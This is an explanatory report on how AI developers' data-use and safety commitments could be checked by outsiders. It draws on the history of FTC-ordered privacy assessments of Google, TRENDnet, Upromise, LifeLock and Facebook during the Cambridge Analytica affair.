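# Making AI Developers' Data-Use and Safety Commitments Externally Verifiable

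## What AI developers promise and what it takes to check a promise

Companies that develop AI models make public promises about data and safety. The data promises cover what a company collects, keeps, shares or uses to train its models. The safety promises cover how it tests a model before release, how it protects the model from theft and misuse, and when it would hold a model back. Both kinds are commitments, meaning public statements by a company about what it does or will do, whether or not a law requires it. Outsiders mostly have to take these commitments on trust because the company holds the evidence.

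The problem of checking a company's promises is older than AI. In 2011 and 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal agency for consumer privacy, ordered Google and Facebook to have an outside firm examine their privacy practices every two years. Other technology companies came under similar orders, and the result is a long record of what outside checks find and miss. AI developers have begun to bring in outside reviewers too. How much a reviewer can establish depends first on what the company promised.

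### What would prove a promise false

Anthropic's current *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for businesses that use its Claude models, include the sentence "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer Content means both what customers submit and what the model returns. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, makes a similar promise to its business customers.

The other promise is about safety. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI can keep that promise only if it measures the model's capabilities before release. It publishes reports on these tests with its models. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

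These promises fail in different ways, and the most useful way to sort commitments is by what would prove them false.

Some promises can be checked against a single event. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the counterpart to OpenAI's framework, that it will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If seven months pass without one, anyone can see the breach. Checking is harder when the event happens inside the company. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of model evaluations three days after the deadline in its own policy. The promise was precise and the breach was clear, but the company's own review brought it to light.

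Other commitments describe a continuing practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had made a new monitoring system compulsory when its most capable models undergo reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. One unmonitored run would break that rule. A verifier who visits once and finds the monitor switched on learns only about that day. To check compliance over a year, the verifier needs complete logs or spot checks that the company cannot predict.

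Anthropic's promise not to train on customer conversations is even harder to verify, because it means showing that something never happened. Finding no customer conversations in one training dataset doesn't show that the others contain none. A verifier would need to know about every dataset and training run, including experiments that never became products, and be sure that the list was complete. The finished model helps little, because it is a vast collection of numbers with no index of the texts that shaped it.

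Finding a customer's document in a training set does not by itself disprove a promise not to train on customer data, although disproof still looks easier than proof. The customer may have agreed to the training. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let customers opt in to a programme that allows the company to train on their data, and OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page limits its no-training promise with the words "by default". The text may also have been on the public web already. A verifier therefore also has to show how the text got into the training set.

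Other commitments depend on a judgement of quality, such as "reasonable safeguards" or OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized". On its own, OpenAI's phrase does not specify a level of risk, and a group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic says it will put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, but that phrase sets no minimum. Two honest verifiers with the same files could disagree about whether a company had kept such a promise, and the company could reject both answers. Nobody can verify a promise like this as it stands, because no observation would count against it.

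To make a promise with a vague adjective checkable, somebody has to replace the adjective with a number, a date or a test. Anthropic does this in places. One way a model can count as "highly capable" under its definition is if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This is hard to measure, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets the criterion, but an outsider could at least dispute the decision.

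Developers may make few precise commitments because a company that names a deadline can publicly miss it. After the three-day delay, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Its reason was sound, since rushed tests are worse, but each addition of flexibility also leaves a verifier with less to hold the company to.

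Developers also revise their commitments. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, as Constantin reported, but two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to classify a new model. A verifier must therefore first establish which wording applied on the day in question. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by keeping its old versions online with a log of changes.

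### Audit, assessment and attestation

Once the wording of a promise is clear, the next step is to define "checking." The professional terms for it are confusing, and some sound stricter than they are.

Suppose a company worries that intruders will guess its employees' passwords, so it requires every password to have at least twelve characters and installs software to enforce the rule. The rule and the software are controls, which are policies or procedures meant to limit a particular risk. A published standard for password strength could supply the criteria, the benchmarks an outsider uses to judge the company. If the managers write that "our staff use strong passwords", that sentence is a management assertion, the company's own statement about its practices.

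*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes a security expert who uses password policies to explain the difference between an assessment and an audit. An assessor checks that the company's written policy is strong, while an auditor tries to open an account with a weak password such as "1234". A commentary published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2018) instead distinguishes the two by their criteria. According to the commentary, an audit measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, whereas an assessment certifies that the company meets a standard it set itself.

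Both distinctions matter, and an audit can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a firm could thoroughly test every control on a list the company wrote and still miss a risk the company left off.

In an attestation, an outside firm gives an opinion on an assertion made by management. Gray, who used to work at the FTC, classes attestation as a type of audit but sharply criticises how it can work in practice. Management selects the criteria, and the reasoning can be circular, with the firm relying on management's assertion that its privacy programme is reasonable to certify that the programme is reasonable. Even an assertion described as "tested" may have been checked only by "inquiry", which in auditors' usage can mean asking employees whether the assertion is true.

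That criticism applies to weak attestations, and better ones are possible. Professional standards forbid an attesting firm from omitting relevant factors that would alter its conclusion. Gray thinks a sufficiently detailed attestation would look much like an audit. Readers learn little from whether the work is called an attestation or an audit, so they have to find out what the firm did.

AI developers already use this vocabulary. OpenAI's enterprise privacy page puts its no-training promise near a statement that it has completed a "SOC 2 audit". SOC 2 is a type of attestation defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and OpenAI says the audit confirmed its controls for security and confidentiality. But a company can protect data from intruders and still train on it. For an attestation to back the no-training promise, management would have to assert that the company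 does not train on the data, and the audit firm would have to examine that assertion.

### How US law reaches a voluntary promise

Many of these commitments were voluntary at first, and Anthropic still calls its policy a voluntary framework. Some of their content has since become law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. But a US company can face legal consequences over a promise even if no statute required it to make one.

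Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Solove and Hartzog's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* describes how this made website privacy policies enforceable. Companies wrote their own rules about personal data, and from the late 1990s the FTC pursued companies that broke them. The FTC could treat a promise not to train on customers' data the same way, but a promise to minimise risk "sufficiently" would be harder to enforce because the FTC would first have to show that the statement was false.

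The FTC also has to learn about the breach. It has a small staff for the size of the economy it oversees, and Solove and Hartzog note that it often depends on consumer complaints, press reports and companies that report themselves. If the FTC then has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, its staff can draw up a complaint and a proposed order. The company may fight the charges before a judge, but almost none do. Of the 154 privacy complaints that Solove and Hartzog reviewed, all but six came with a settlement.

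The settlement is a consent order. By signing, the company admits no liability but gives up its right to have a court review the order. The FTC normally takes public comments for thirty days and then decides whether to make the order final. A company usually pays nothing for a first deception under Section 5, particularly where consumers lost no money directly. Once the order is final, however, the company faces civil penalties for breaking it. These were up to $16,000 per violation when Solove and Hartzog wrote in 2014 and $41,484 by the time of Gray's paper four years later.

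Gray explains that when the FTC has issued an order itself, the Department of Justice, rather than the FTC, normally brings the penalty case. It has to prove the violation on the balance of the evidence, but not that any consumer suffered harm. Critics say this arrangement lets a company escape penalties for its first privacy failure, and the IAPP commentary suggests that it may escape them for later failures too. An order is a negotiated contract with carefully limited clauses, so it may not cover the company's next failure.

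FTC privacy orders differ in detail but have similar terms. The company must not misrepresent its privacy practices again. It must set up and document a comprehensive privacy programme, with controls suited to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data. It must also keep records and tell the FTC about corporate changes that could affect compliance. Many orders require an assessment report every two years from, in the standard wording, a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional". The assessor must describe the company's safeguards, explain why they suit the company and certify that they work. In 86 of the 154 orders that Solove and Hartzog analysed, some of the duties lasted twenty years.

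The standard clause weakens this seemingly strong design. It requires a programme "reasonably designed" to "address" privacy risks. As Gray points out, that is a weaker duty than protecting privacy reasonably, and the FTC must prove what was unreasonable. An order issued over a broken promise can therefore depend on a judgement of the programme's quality.

Consumers cannot sue under Section 5. A business customer can bring a claim under its contract, but Anthropic's terms send disputes to arbitration and, with limited exceptions, cap the company's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The customer would also need a way to verify that the company had trained on its data.

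### Five design questions

Schemes for checking commitments range from an accountant's visit to a cryptographic proof, but the same five questions reveal most of their weaknesses: who sets the criteria; who chooses, pays and directs the verifier; what the verifier can see and test; who reads the report; and what happens if the developer fails the check.

Criteria come first because they limit what the verifier can find. A company that writes its own criteria will tend to cover the risks it already knows about. Gray observes that the FTC's privacy cases have usually arisen from things that a company overlooked or failed to explain to consumers, seldom from deliberate wrongdoing. Self-written criteria are worst at catching these failures. Detailed public alternatives exist, such as the accountancy profession's "generally accepted privacy principles", but the early FTC orders did not require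 anyone to use them.

A verifier has a reason to be lenient if it hopes for next year's contract or takes instructions from the company it is examining. The contracts between assessors and companies under FTC orders are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what the company asked the assessor to do. Gray proposes that assessors report directly to the FTC. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic tries to protect reviewers' independence by restricting who can be chosen. A reviewing organisation may hold no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic still picks the reviewers, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has to approve the choice.

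An independent verifier can do little without good access. Gray says the key part of a privacy audit is usually a map of data flows, which traces where personal information enters a company, where it goes and who can reach it. Without one, she argues, it is practically impossible to evaluate compliance with any standard. The equivalent for a no-training promise would be a record of every route from a customer's conversation to a training run. For safety commitments, the difference in access is whether the verifier can run the tests or only read the company's account of them. Anthropic promises its outside reviewers a nearly complete copy of the risk report and expects to spend some time answering their questions. Its rules for these reviews do not promise access to the model, so reviewers can judge the report's reasoning more easily than the facts it relies on.

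Readers provide a second check on a report, since a customer or a rival's engineer may notice that it skips an important product. This was unlikely with the public versions of the FTC assessments, which were heavily redacted and which researchers and advocacy groups could get only by filing freedom-of-information requests, according to the IAPP commentary. Companies do have trade secrets and security details to protect, so Anthropic asks its reviewers to write a public report and to state in it whether the redactions were justified. It guarantees a full review of this kind only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions.

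If a failure has no consequences, the company can treat the report as a formality. Under a consent order, the consequence is a possible penalty case, though Gray warns against assuming that the threat of massive fines deters anybody. Without an order, the only consequence may be embarrassment. Anthropic says it will promptly tell its board if it substantiates an employee's report that the company broke its safety policy and the breach involves a material safety risk. It has discretion over whether to tell the public too.

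## The first FTC privacy assessments: Google, Upromise and LifeLock

### The Buzz launch and the promise of audits

On 9 February 2010, Google added a social network called Buzz to Gmail. Users who opened their inboxes that day saw two buttons, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". According to the FTC's announcement, Google enrolled some of the people who clicked "Nah" in parts of the network anyway. It did not adequately tell those who clicked "Sweet!" that Buzz would, by default, publish the names of the people they emailed most. Some users' most frequent contacts included ex-spouses, patients or competitors.

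Google had promised in its privacy policy to ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose. Outsiders could easily spot the breach because users could see their own contacts on public pages. Thousands complained, and Google changed the product twice within days. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed a complaint with the FTC a week after the launch, as EPIC's *In re Google Buzz* recounts.

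Google agreed to settle in March 2011, and the order became final that October. It was the first FTC settlement to require a company to set up a comprehensive privacy programme. The FTC announced that it also required "regular, independent privacy audits" for twenty years. Google's blog post mentioned only "an independent review of our privacy procedures", which proved to be the more accurate description. Search Engine Land's *Twenty Year FTC “Privacy Audit” Intended To Punish, Make Example Of Google* compared the two statements.

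FTC officials expected a lot from these reviews, according to statements from the time that Gray collected. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that auditors would check that Google and Facebook were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". His colleague Maneesha Mithal explained that a security audit looks for unauthorised access to data, whereas a privacy audit would also cover authorised access, meaning what the company itself does with the data. James Kohm of the enforcement division thought an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he did not want an auditor who would "rubber stamp" a company's procedures. In an October 2011 letter, the FTC wrote that the assessor would have to certify that Google's protections "meet or exceed" those the order required.

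### Seven points in twenty-two pages

Google told the FTC in a progress report that it had chosen the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor, according to the Benton Institute's *Google tells FTC of progress on privacy*. PwC dated its first assessment 22 June 2012, and EPIC obtained a 22-page copy through a freedom-of-information request.

Gray reduces the assessment to seven points. Google has a written privacy programme and employees who work on it. It has a process for assessing privacy risks and procedures for addressing them. It monitors whether the programme works, has contracts with third parties capable of protecting privacy, and adjusts the programme when the business changes. PwC had to find some evidence for each point. The evidence included a published privacy policy, privacy training for some employees, settings users could change, and a form for managers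 to fill in when a privacy issue arose.

Gray accepts that a programme like this might be enough for a small start-up, but it is a very low standard for Google. A company could satisfy all seven points and still launch a product like Buzz, because none of them requires checking whether a new product uses old data in a way that users never agreed to.

The FTC left the most important choice, the assessment criteria, to Google's management, which used a customised checklist that bears no resemblance to the accountancy profession's privacy principles. This complied with the order, which required procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession. The profession only recommends its privacy principles, so an assessor can ignore them and still meet the requirement by following the general rules for attestations.

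PwC did write that it "independently tested" every privacy control on management's list, using a combination of "inquiry, observation, inspection, and/or examination" where appropriate. Because of the "and/or", a reader cannot tell which controls PwC examined in operation and which it only asked employees about. Gray could not show that PwC only asked employees about the controls, because the FTC blacked out the details. But professional standards would have allowed weak evidence. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reports that an assessor needs only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, so in practice a written policy often counts as evidence.

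There was already some reason to worry that PwC trusted its clients too much. Gray notes that in November 2011 the US body that oversees company auditors reported serious problems in more than a third of the PwC financial audits it had inspected. One problem was "excessive reliance on management representations". These findings are not direct evidence about PwC's work for Google, because they concern financial audits, but relying too heavily on what management says would be the most damaging habit in an attestation.

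PwC also put all of Google's products into one assessment, although search, email, YouTube and self-driving cars collect very different information and carry different risks. According to Gray, guidance for attestations seems to require a separate assessment for each product line at a company this large. PwC described a business with 30,000 employees and 70 offices in 40 countries, but sorted all user data into three categories: log data, account data and a third that the FTC redacted. A later assessment excluded Motorola for more than a year after Google bought it.

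The public version contained even less detail. NFOIC's *Google privacy audit leaves lingering questions* reports that the FTC withheld descriptions of how Google stored account data, assessed privacy risks and tested its safeguards. The FTC also redacted parts of PwC's findings on whether the controls worked, so an outside engineer had almost no detail to use in challenging the conclusion.

### How the opinion becomes circular

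The Google assessment shows how the circular reasoning that Gray criticises comes about.

Google's managers wrote a description of the company's privacy programme and attached it, along with a list of controls, to their assertion that the programme was in place and its controls worked. PwC then looked for evidence of the controls on the list. It gave its opinion that the controls worked well enough to provide "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' privacy, "based upon the Google Privacy Program" described in the attachment.

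So PwC assessed Google against a document that Google had written itself. If management had left out a risk, the list would contain no control for PwC to test, and the opinion would still be clean. Gray quotes a security expert who likens a similar certification to a company having "successfully performed a high-jump over a bar of their own design".

The assessment was not completely circular, because PwC could have caught Google claiming to run training courses that did not exist. But while an opinion of this kind can expose a company that lies about its procedures, it cannot show that the procedures are the right ones. Gray also thinks management assertions are arguably an unsuitable basis for any privacy audit of a company that has recently misled a regulator. In 2012, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined Google for being less than forthright during an FCC investigation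 of Street View, whose camera cars had also collected data from people's home wi-fi networks.

EY used the same method as the previous firm. Its *Independent Assessor's Transmittal Letter on Google LLC's Privacy Program* (2022) covers April 2016 to April 2018 and accompanies a report that again rests on management's assertion. The letter also became public through a request by EPIC.

### What the assessors left out

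Gray argues that the Google and Facebook assessments left out at least five things that could have changed their conclusions, and that the FTC could have sent the reports back for that reason alone.

Gray begins with the fair information principles, which are long-standing privacy norms. They include telling people what a company collects, giving them a choice, letting them see their data, keeping it secure, limiting its use and offering a remedy when something goes wrong. She thinks an assessor who skips one should have to say why. Buzz was largely a failure to limit use, because Google took contact lists it held for email and used them for a social network.

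The assessments also show no sign of a data-flow map. Gray's sources on the value of such maps include a privacy audit checklist by Keith Enright, who was Google's privacy legal director by the time she wrote. A map would have had to show data flowing from Gmail address books to public Buzz profiles, and someone would have had to explain that flow.

On notice and consent, PwC confirmed that Google had a privacy policy but does not appear to have examined whether users understood what they were agreeing to. Gray argues that a company has not obtained its customers' consent to a practice if it knows, or should know, that they do not understand it. An assessor could test this by showing ordinary users the consent screens and asking what they think will happen.

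The fourth omission she identifies is the most directly relevant to broken promises. Large companies make statements about privacy in help pages, videos and interviews as well as in their official policies. Google had a YouTube channel devoted to the subject. The assessors do not seem to have listed these statements or checked whether Google kept to them.

Finally, an assessment should include any known violations of the company's order during the period it covers. The first Google assessment covered a period in which Google violated its order.

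Gray worked from redacted copies, so some of the material she found missing may have been redacted. This limits her findings about data maps and consent. The redactions are a weaker defence for the FTC, which had the full reports and accepted them.

### The Safari case

Google's advertising network, DoubleClick, used cookies, small pieces of text that websites store on visitors' computers, to follow people from site to site and show them targeted advertisements. Apple's Safari browser blocked most cookies of this kind by default. Google told Safari users that leaving this setting unchanged "effectively accomplishes the same thing" as opting out of its tracking cookie.

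For several months in 2011 and 2012 this was untrue. According to the FTC's announcement of the penalty, Google used an exception in Safari's default setting to place a temporary cookie from the DoubleClick domain. Once Safari had accepted that cookie, it accepted others from the same domain, including the tracking cookie that Google had said the browser would block.

In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest civil penalty for breaking an FTC order, and to disable the cookies. One of the five commissioners, Thomas Rosch, voted against the settlement because Google denied liability.

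PwC had signed its report less than two months earlier. In it, PwC stated that Google "has implemented and maintains a comprehensive Privacy Program", and the public version does not mention Safari. The problem was already public when PwC signed. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher, had published his analysis of the cookies on 17 February 2012, and *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it the same day.

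Accounts differ on who found the breach first, but none credits the assessor. MLex credits the newspaper with prompting the FTC to act. The FTC says it was already investigating in December 2011, but it declined to tell ProPublica what it had known before Mayer. Stanford CIS's *The Origins of the Investigation into Google Privacy Violations* cites documents and interviews that support the FTC's claim to have started before Mayer approached it. A researcher could find this breach from outside because the cookies arrived on users' own computers, where he could watch them.

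The FTC based the penalty on a separate clause of the order, which forbade Google to misrepresent how much control users had over the collection of their data. It did not try to prove that Google's privacy programme was unreasonable. Gray, then an FTC enforcement attorney, and a colleague answered questions from the public about the settlement. In the FTC's 2012 transcript, they say the agency needed to show only that Google had given a false privacy assurance, and that Google's intentions were irrelevant to liability. Google's statement about Safari was specific enough to be false. It appeared outside the official privacy policy, but an inventory of promises would have brought it to PwC's attention.

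Gray therefore had inside knowledge of the Safari case when she criticised the assessment for ignoring it. Although she wasn't neutral, she knew what a useful report would have contained.

### Hoofnagle and the TRENDnet cameras

Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, reached similar conclusions two years before Gray. His 2016 article, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, begins by arguing that fines are too weak. France fined Google €150,000 in 2014, and Hoofnagle thinks a fine would have to reach nine figures to change how a dominant platform behaves. By that measure, even the Safari penalty was too small. Regulators therefore depend on monitoring, which they hand to accountants and security consultants because privacy failures are hard to observe and understand. These firms, he writes, have a lucrative and growing business in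 assessments, which check whether managers' claims are true. Policymakers mistake these assessments for formal audits. The mistake also affects people outside the United States, because regulators elsewhere rely on the FTC to watch companies that serve their own citizens.

His two examples are Google and TRENDnet, a maker of home cameras. He found the Google report implausibly short for a company with so many products. TRENDnet sold its cameras for home security and baby monitoring and called them "secure", but according to the FTC's 2014 announcement of its final order, faulty software let anyone who had a camera's internet address watch the video and sometimes listen. The flaw exposed the private lives of hundreds of people. The order required outside assessments of TRENDnet's security programme for twenty years.

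Hoofnagle obtained TRENDnet's 2014 assessment through a freedom-of-information request and used it to illustrate why the model suits the FTC badly. Google's order covered an enormous business and a vague duty to address privacy risks, so the difficulty of the job could explain the poor result. TRENDnet's original failure, by contrast, was simple. A tester with a camera and an internet connection could check whether strangers could see the picture. But an assessment that only evaluates managers' claims about security does not have to include even that easy test.

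Hoofnagle also doubted that better assessors would have made the Google order effective. A 2016 review of his book *Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy* quotes his warning that Google could comply with the order "substantially" and still protect privacy inadequately. If so, PwC's clean report may have been correct about Google's compliance but of little use to Gmail users. Vladeck later had second thoughts about the orders too, telling MLex, "Now that we know what we know, we probably would write them differently."

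### Upromise and the missing toolbar

The FTC did reject an assessment in the case of Upromise, a rewards service for people saving for college. Upromise offered a browser toolbar, an add-on that can record what its user does online. An early version collected information including credit card and Social Security numbers and sent it over the internet unencrypted, according to the Hunton Privacy Blog (2017). In 2012 the FTC ordered the company to disclose clearly what any future toolbar collected and to obtain outside assessments of any service that included a toolbar.

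Upromise then released a toolbar called RewardU. The company disclosed the toolbar's data collection, but according to the National Law Review, users had to click a link or scroll down two full screens to find the explanation, which was in the second paragraph of what looked like a footnote. Upromise also submitted assessments, but they evaluated other parts of its business. In its March 2017 complaint, the FTC called them "impermissibly narrow in scope" because the assessor had not evaluated the toolbar.

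The FTC could prove this charge because the 2012 order specified what had to be assessed. Anyone comparing the order with the report could see that the toolbar was missing. An equally large gap in Google's assessment would have been much harder to prove, because Google's order required a comprehensive programme and let the company define what that included.

Even so, the FTC was slow. It alleged violations from March 2013 to January 2016, according to JD Supra, and filed its complaint more than a year after they ended. Upromise paid $500,000. The FTC seldom reveals what prompts its privacy investigations, as Gray notes, so the complaint does not show whether someone at the agency spotted the omission by reading the assessments.

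Gray points out that under the new order the FTC had to approve the assessment's scope and design in advance, as well as the assessor. Under the earlier arrangement, the agency could object to a narrow assessment only after receiving it, by which time the toolbar had been collecting data for months or years. Advance approval works only if FTC staff know enough about the company to notice what a proposed scope leaves out, which is easier for one toolbar than for all of Google.

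The order also required a specialist in website design and user experience to certify that any disclosure was clear and prominent and that consumers had given express consent. This requirement addresses the gap Gray found in the Google report, where an accountant had confirmed that a privacy policy existed. It also shows that the FTC could write a demanding assessment clause when it knew which failure it wanted to prevent.

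### LifeLock and the value of a clean certificate

Upromise had submitted the wrong assessment. LifeLock, which sold identity theft protection, raised a harder problem because an outside firm had examined and approved its security.

A 2010 federal court order required LifeLock to maintain a comprehensive security programme for its customers' data, which included Social Security and bank account numbers. In 2015 the FTC accused the company of failing to do so between late 2012 and early 2014, and of falsely advertising that it protected data as well as a bank would. LifeLock settled for $100 million. During the disputed period it had held a certificate of compliance with the payment card industry's data security standard. Its problems had come up instead through a whistleblower, who claimed that it was not complying with the order. LifeLock told investors in 2014 that it had met FTC staff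 to discuss the claim.

Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from the settlement. In Gray's summary, she argued that the FTC should not fault a company's data security if a third-party assessor had approved it.

There is a lot to be said for this. The FTC had built its system of oversight on outside professionals, and a company that hires a qualified one and passes has done what the regulator told it to do. If the FTC can later decide that the professional was wrong, the company cannot know in advance whether it is complying. The burden of proof also favoured LifeLock. Because a court had issued the order, the FTC had to bring a contempt case, which requires "clear and convincing" evidence rather than the ordinary balance of probabilities. Courts also expect the FTC to show that the company disobeyed an express and unequivocal command. When the command is to keep security reasonable and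 a competent specialist has found that it was, it is hard to see how evidence to the contrary could be clear and convincing.

Ohlhausen's argument is stronger for LifeLock than it would have been for Google. The card industry, not LifeLock, had written the criteria, and the FTC had just made the same standard central to its settlement with the hotel company Wyndham.

The majority answered that a certificate is important evidence of whether security is reasonable, but is not conclusive. The order required LifeLock to protect its customers' data, and the certificate could help show that it had done so but did not replace that duty. The commissioners added that the Wyndham settlement required protections beyond the ordinary card-industry certificate. The card-industry standard is also meant to protect payment card data, and LifeLock held a great deal of other information that thieves would want.

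The majority was right on the main point, because if a clean report barred the FTC from acting, a company could make itself immune by choosing its own criteria. Gray makes the related point that an assessor may decide a weakness is not a "material deficiency" and the FTC may reasonably disagree. But Ohlhausen had identified a real problem. A certificate that offers no protection at all gives companies little reason to pay for a thorough examination, and they will be tempted to buy the cheapest one that meets the order.

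Because the case settled, no court decided between them, and in 2018 Gray still thought a company could argue that its assessor's approval bound the FTC. She cites a 1987 case against American Hospital Supply as a possible middle course. The company had notified the FTC that it had acquired companies making products its order prohibited. The court held that the notice did not excuse the violation but counted in favour of a lower penalty.

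## Facebook from 2012 to 2019: clean assessments during the Cambridge Analytica affair

In 2012 Facebook came under an FTC order with the same kind of assessment clause as Google's, and it also hired PwC. Over the next five years PwC gave the company three clean reports. During the period covered by the second report, an outside researcher used a Facebook quiz app to collect data on up to 87 million people. Facebook learned during the third period that he had sold data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign.

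### What Facebook promised about outside apps

Outside developers had been building games, quizzes and other apps for Facebook since 2007. Anyone who installed an app gave it access to their profile and, by default, to much of what their friends had posted. Friends could prevent this only through a separate settings page for apps, which they had little reason to visit if they didn't use apps. So when users limited a post to "Only Friends", they also shared it with the developers of their friends' apps. This was the first count in the complaint that accompanies the order in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*. Another count concerned the "Verified Apps" badge, for which Facebook had charged developers up to $375. The FTC alleged that Facebook had done no more to check the security of the roughly 254 apps with the badge than it had for other apps.

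The order dealt with both problems. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far users could control their information, how far third parties could access it, or what Facebook did to verify a third party's protections. Facebook had to tell users prominently and get their express consent before sharing restricted information in ways that materially exceeded their settings. It also had to run a privacy programme that identified foreseeable risks of unauthorised collection, use or disclosure, and to test its controls against those risks.

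Commissioner Thomas Rosch, who also opposed the Safari settlement, doubted that the order clearly covered deception by the apps themselves. The majority replied that Facebook would be liable if an app's conduct contradicted Facebook's promises about it.

Facebook chose its assessor, subject to approval by an FTC official. Only the first report went to the agency automatically. Facebook kept the later ones and had ten days to hand them over if the FTC asked. It also had to keep for five years any document that might "contradict, qualify, or call into question" its compliance, and the FTC could ask for those too.

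### The harvest and the assessment periods

Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built the quiz app. According to EPIC, about 270,000 people took part, believing their data was for academic use. The app also collected data on their friends, reaching some 320 people for each quiz taker. Facebook's rules prohibited developers from passing such data to a data broker, but Kogan passed it to Cambridge Analytica.

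The dates below come from EPIC's account of its lawsuit to obtain the assessments, the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), and Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Fourth Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2025) in a lawsuit by Facebook investors.

| Date | Event | PwC's assessment period |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | The order takes effect | First: 180 days, to 11 February 2013 |
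| December 2012 | Facebook removes a warning about apps from its desktop privacy page | First |
| September 2013 | Facebook's staff check a set of apps and find them requesting friends' data on a huge scale | Second: to 11 February 2015 |
| April 2014 | Facebook announces that apps will lose access to friends' data, but gives existing apps another year | Second |
| 2014 | Cambridge Analytica's collection of Facebook data begins | Second |
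| April 2015 | Facebook closes the access, except for more than two dozen chosen developers | Third: to 11 February 2017 |
| December 2015 | *The Guardian* links Cambridge Analytica to data on millions of Facebook users | Third |
| April 2017 | PwC completes its third clean report | After the third period |
| March 2018 | The affair becomes a worldwide scandal | After the third period |

The SEC (2019), which regulates US financial markets, alleged that Facebook knew by December 2015 that a researcher had improperly sold information on tens of millions of users. Some employees had discussed Cambridge Analytica that September. Facebook said in *Document Holds the Potential for Confusion* (2019) that the September discussion concerned unconfirmed reports of scraping, the automated copying of public pages, and had nothing to do with Kogan, the researcher. From either date, Facebook had more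 than a year left in the third assessment period to tell its assessor.

### What PwC examined and what the public could read

In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described its privacy programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. Facebook wrote the assertions, listed the controls, and gave PwC the documents describing them. PwC interviewed employees, made observations "physically or online", and recorded its tests and results for each control.

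The unredacted passages include a control that bears directly on Kogan. The second and third reports both state that Facebook had mechanisms to obtain users' consent before it disclosed their non-public information to developers, and that it required those developers to agree to its policies. Both statements could pass a test, because people who installed an app saw a consent screen and developers had to tick a box accepting Facebook's policies. But those people's friends had not consented themselves, and ticking the box did not show that a developer would obey the rules. The Justice Department later alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers or apps beyond this. An automated tool confirmed that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but nobody checked whether the policy complied with Facebook's rules.

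For the two years to 11 February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' privacy. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes the words that followed: "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". Like the opinion on Google, this one was circular because it relied on management's own description of the privacy program.

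The FTC completely blacked out more than half of the public version's 54 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems*. As with Google, outsiders could read the conclusion but little of the testing behind it. The Daily Herald's *Facebook's handpicked watchdogs gave it high marks for privacy* noted that no named individual had signed any of the reports.

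FTC staff had the full text of PwC's assessments and asked questions about them. Their letters of June 2015 and June 2017 concerned companies Facebook had bought, because PwC had excluded independently run affiliates from its work. The second letter came eighteen months after *The Guardian* first reported on Cambridge Analytica. PwC addressed its answers to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded them to the FTC. The 2017 answer simply confirmed that Facebook's description of its process matched the controls PwC had tested. PwC had offered in 2015 to discuss its scope directly with the FTC, but EPIC found that the agency took the replies to both letters at face value.

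### What would have alerted the assessor

PwC would probably have missed Kogan's app even if it had picked some apps and traced the data they took from Facebook. More than 13,000 apps were requesting friends' data every day in 2014, so a random sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of including his.

An assessor who counted apps' requests for data would very likely have found the underlying weakness, because Facebook's own staff found it that way in September 2013. One app had made more than 450 million requests, about 33 times the number of its monthly users. An employee wrote, "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". An assessor who then asked where the data had gone would not have found out. The Justice Department alleged that when Facebook investigated its developers in 2018, it could not establish where most of the data had gone or how developers had used it.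 An assessor could have reported that gap as a finding without identifying any developer who had misused data.

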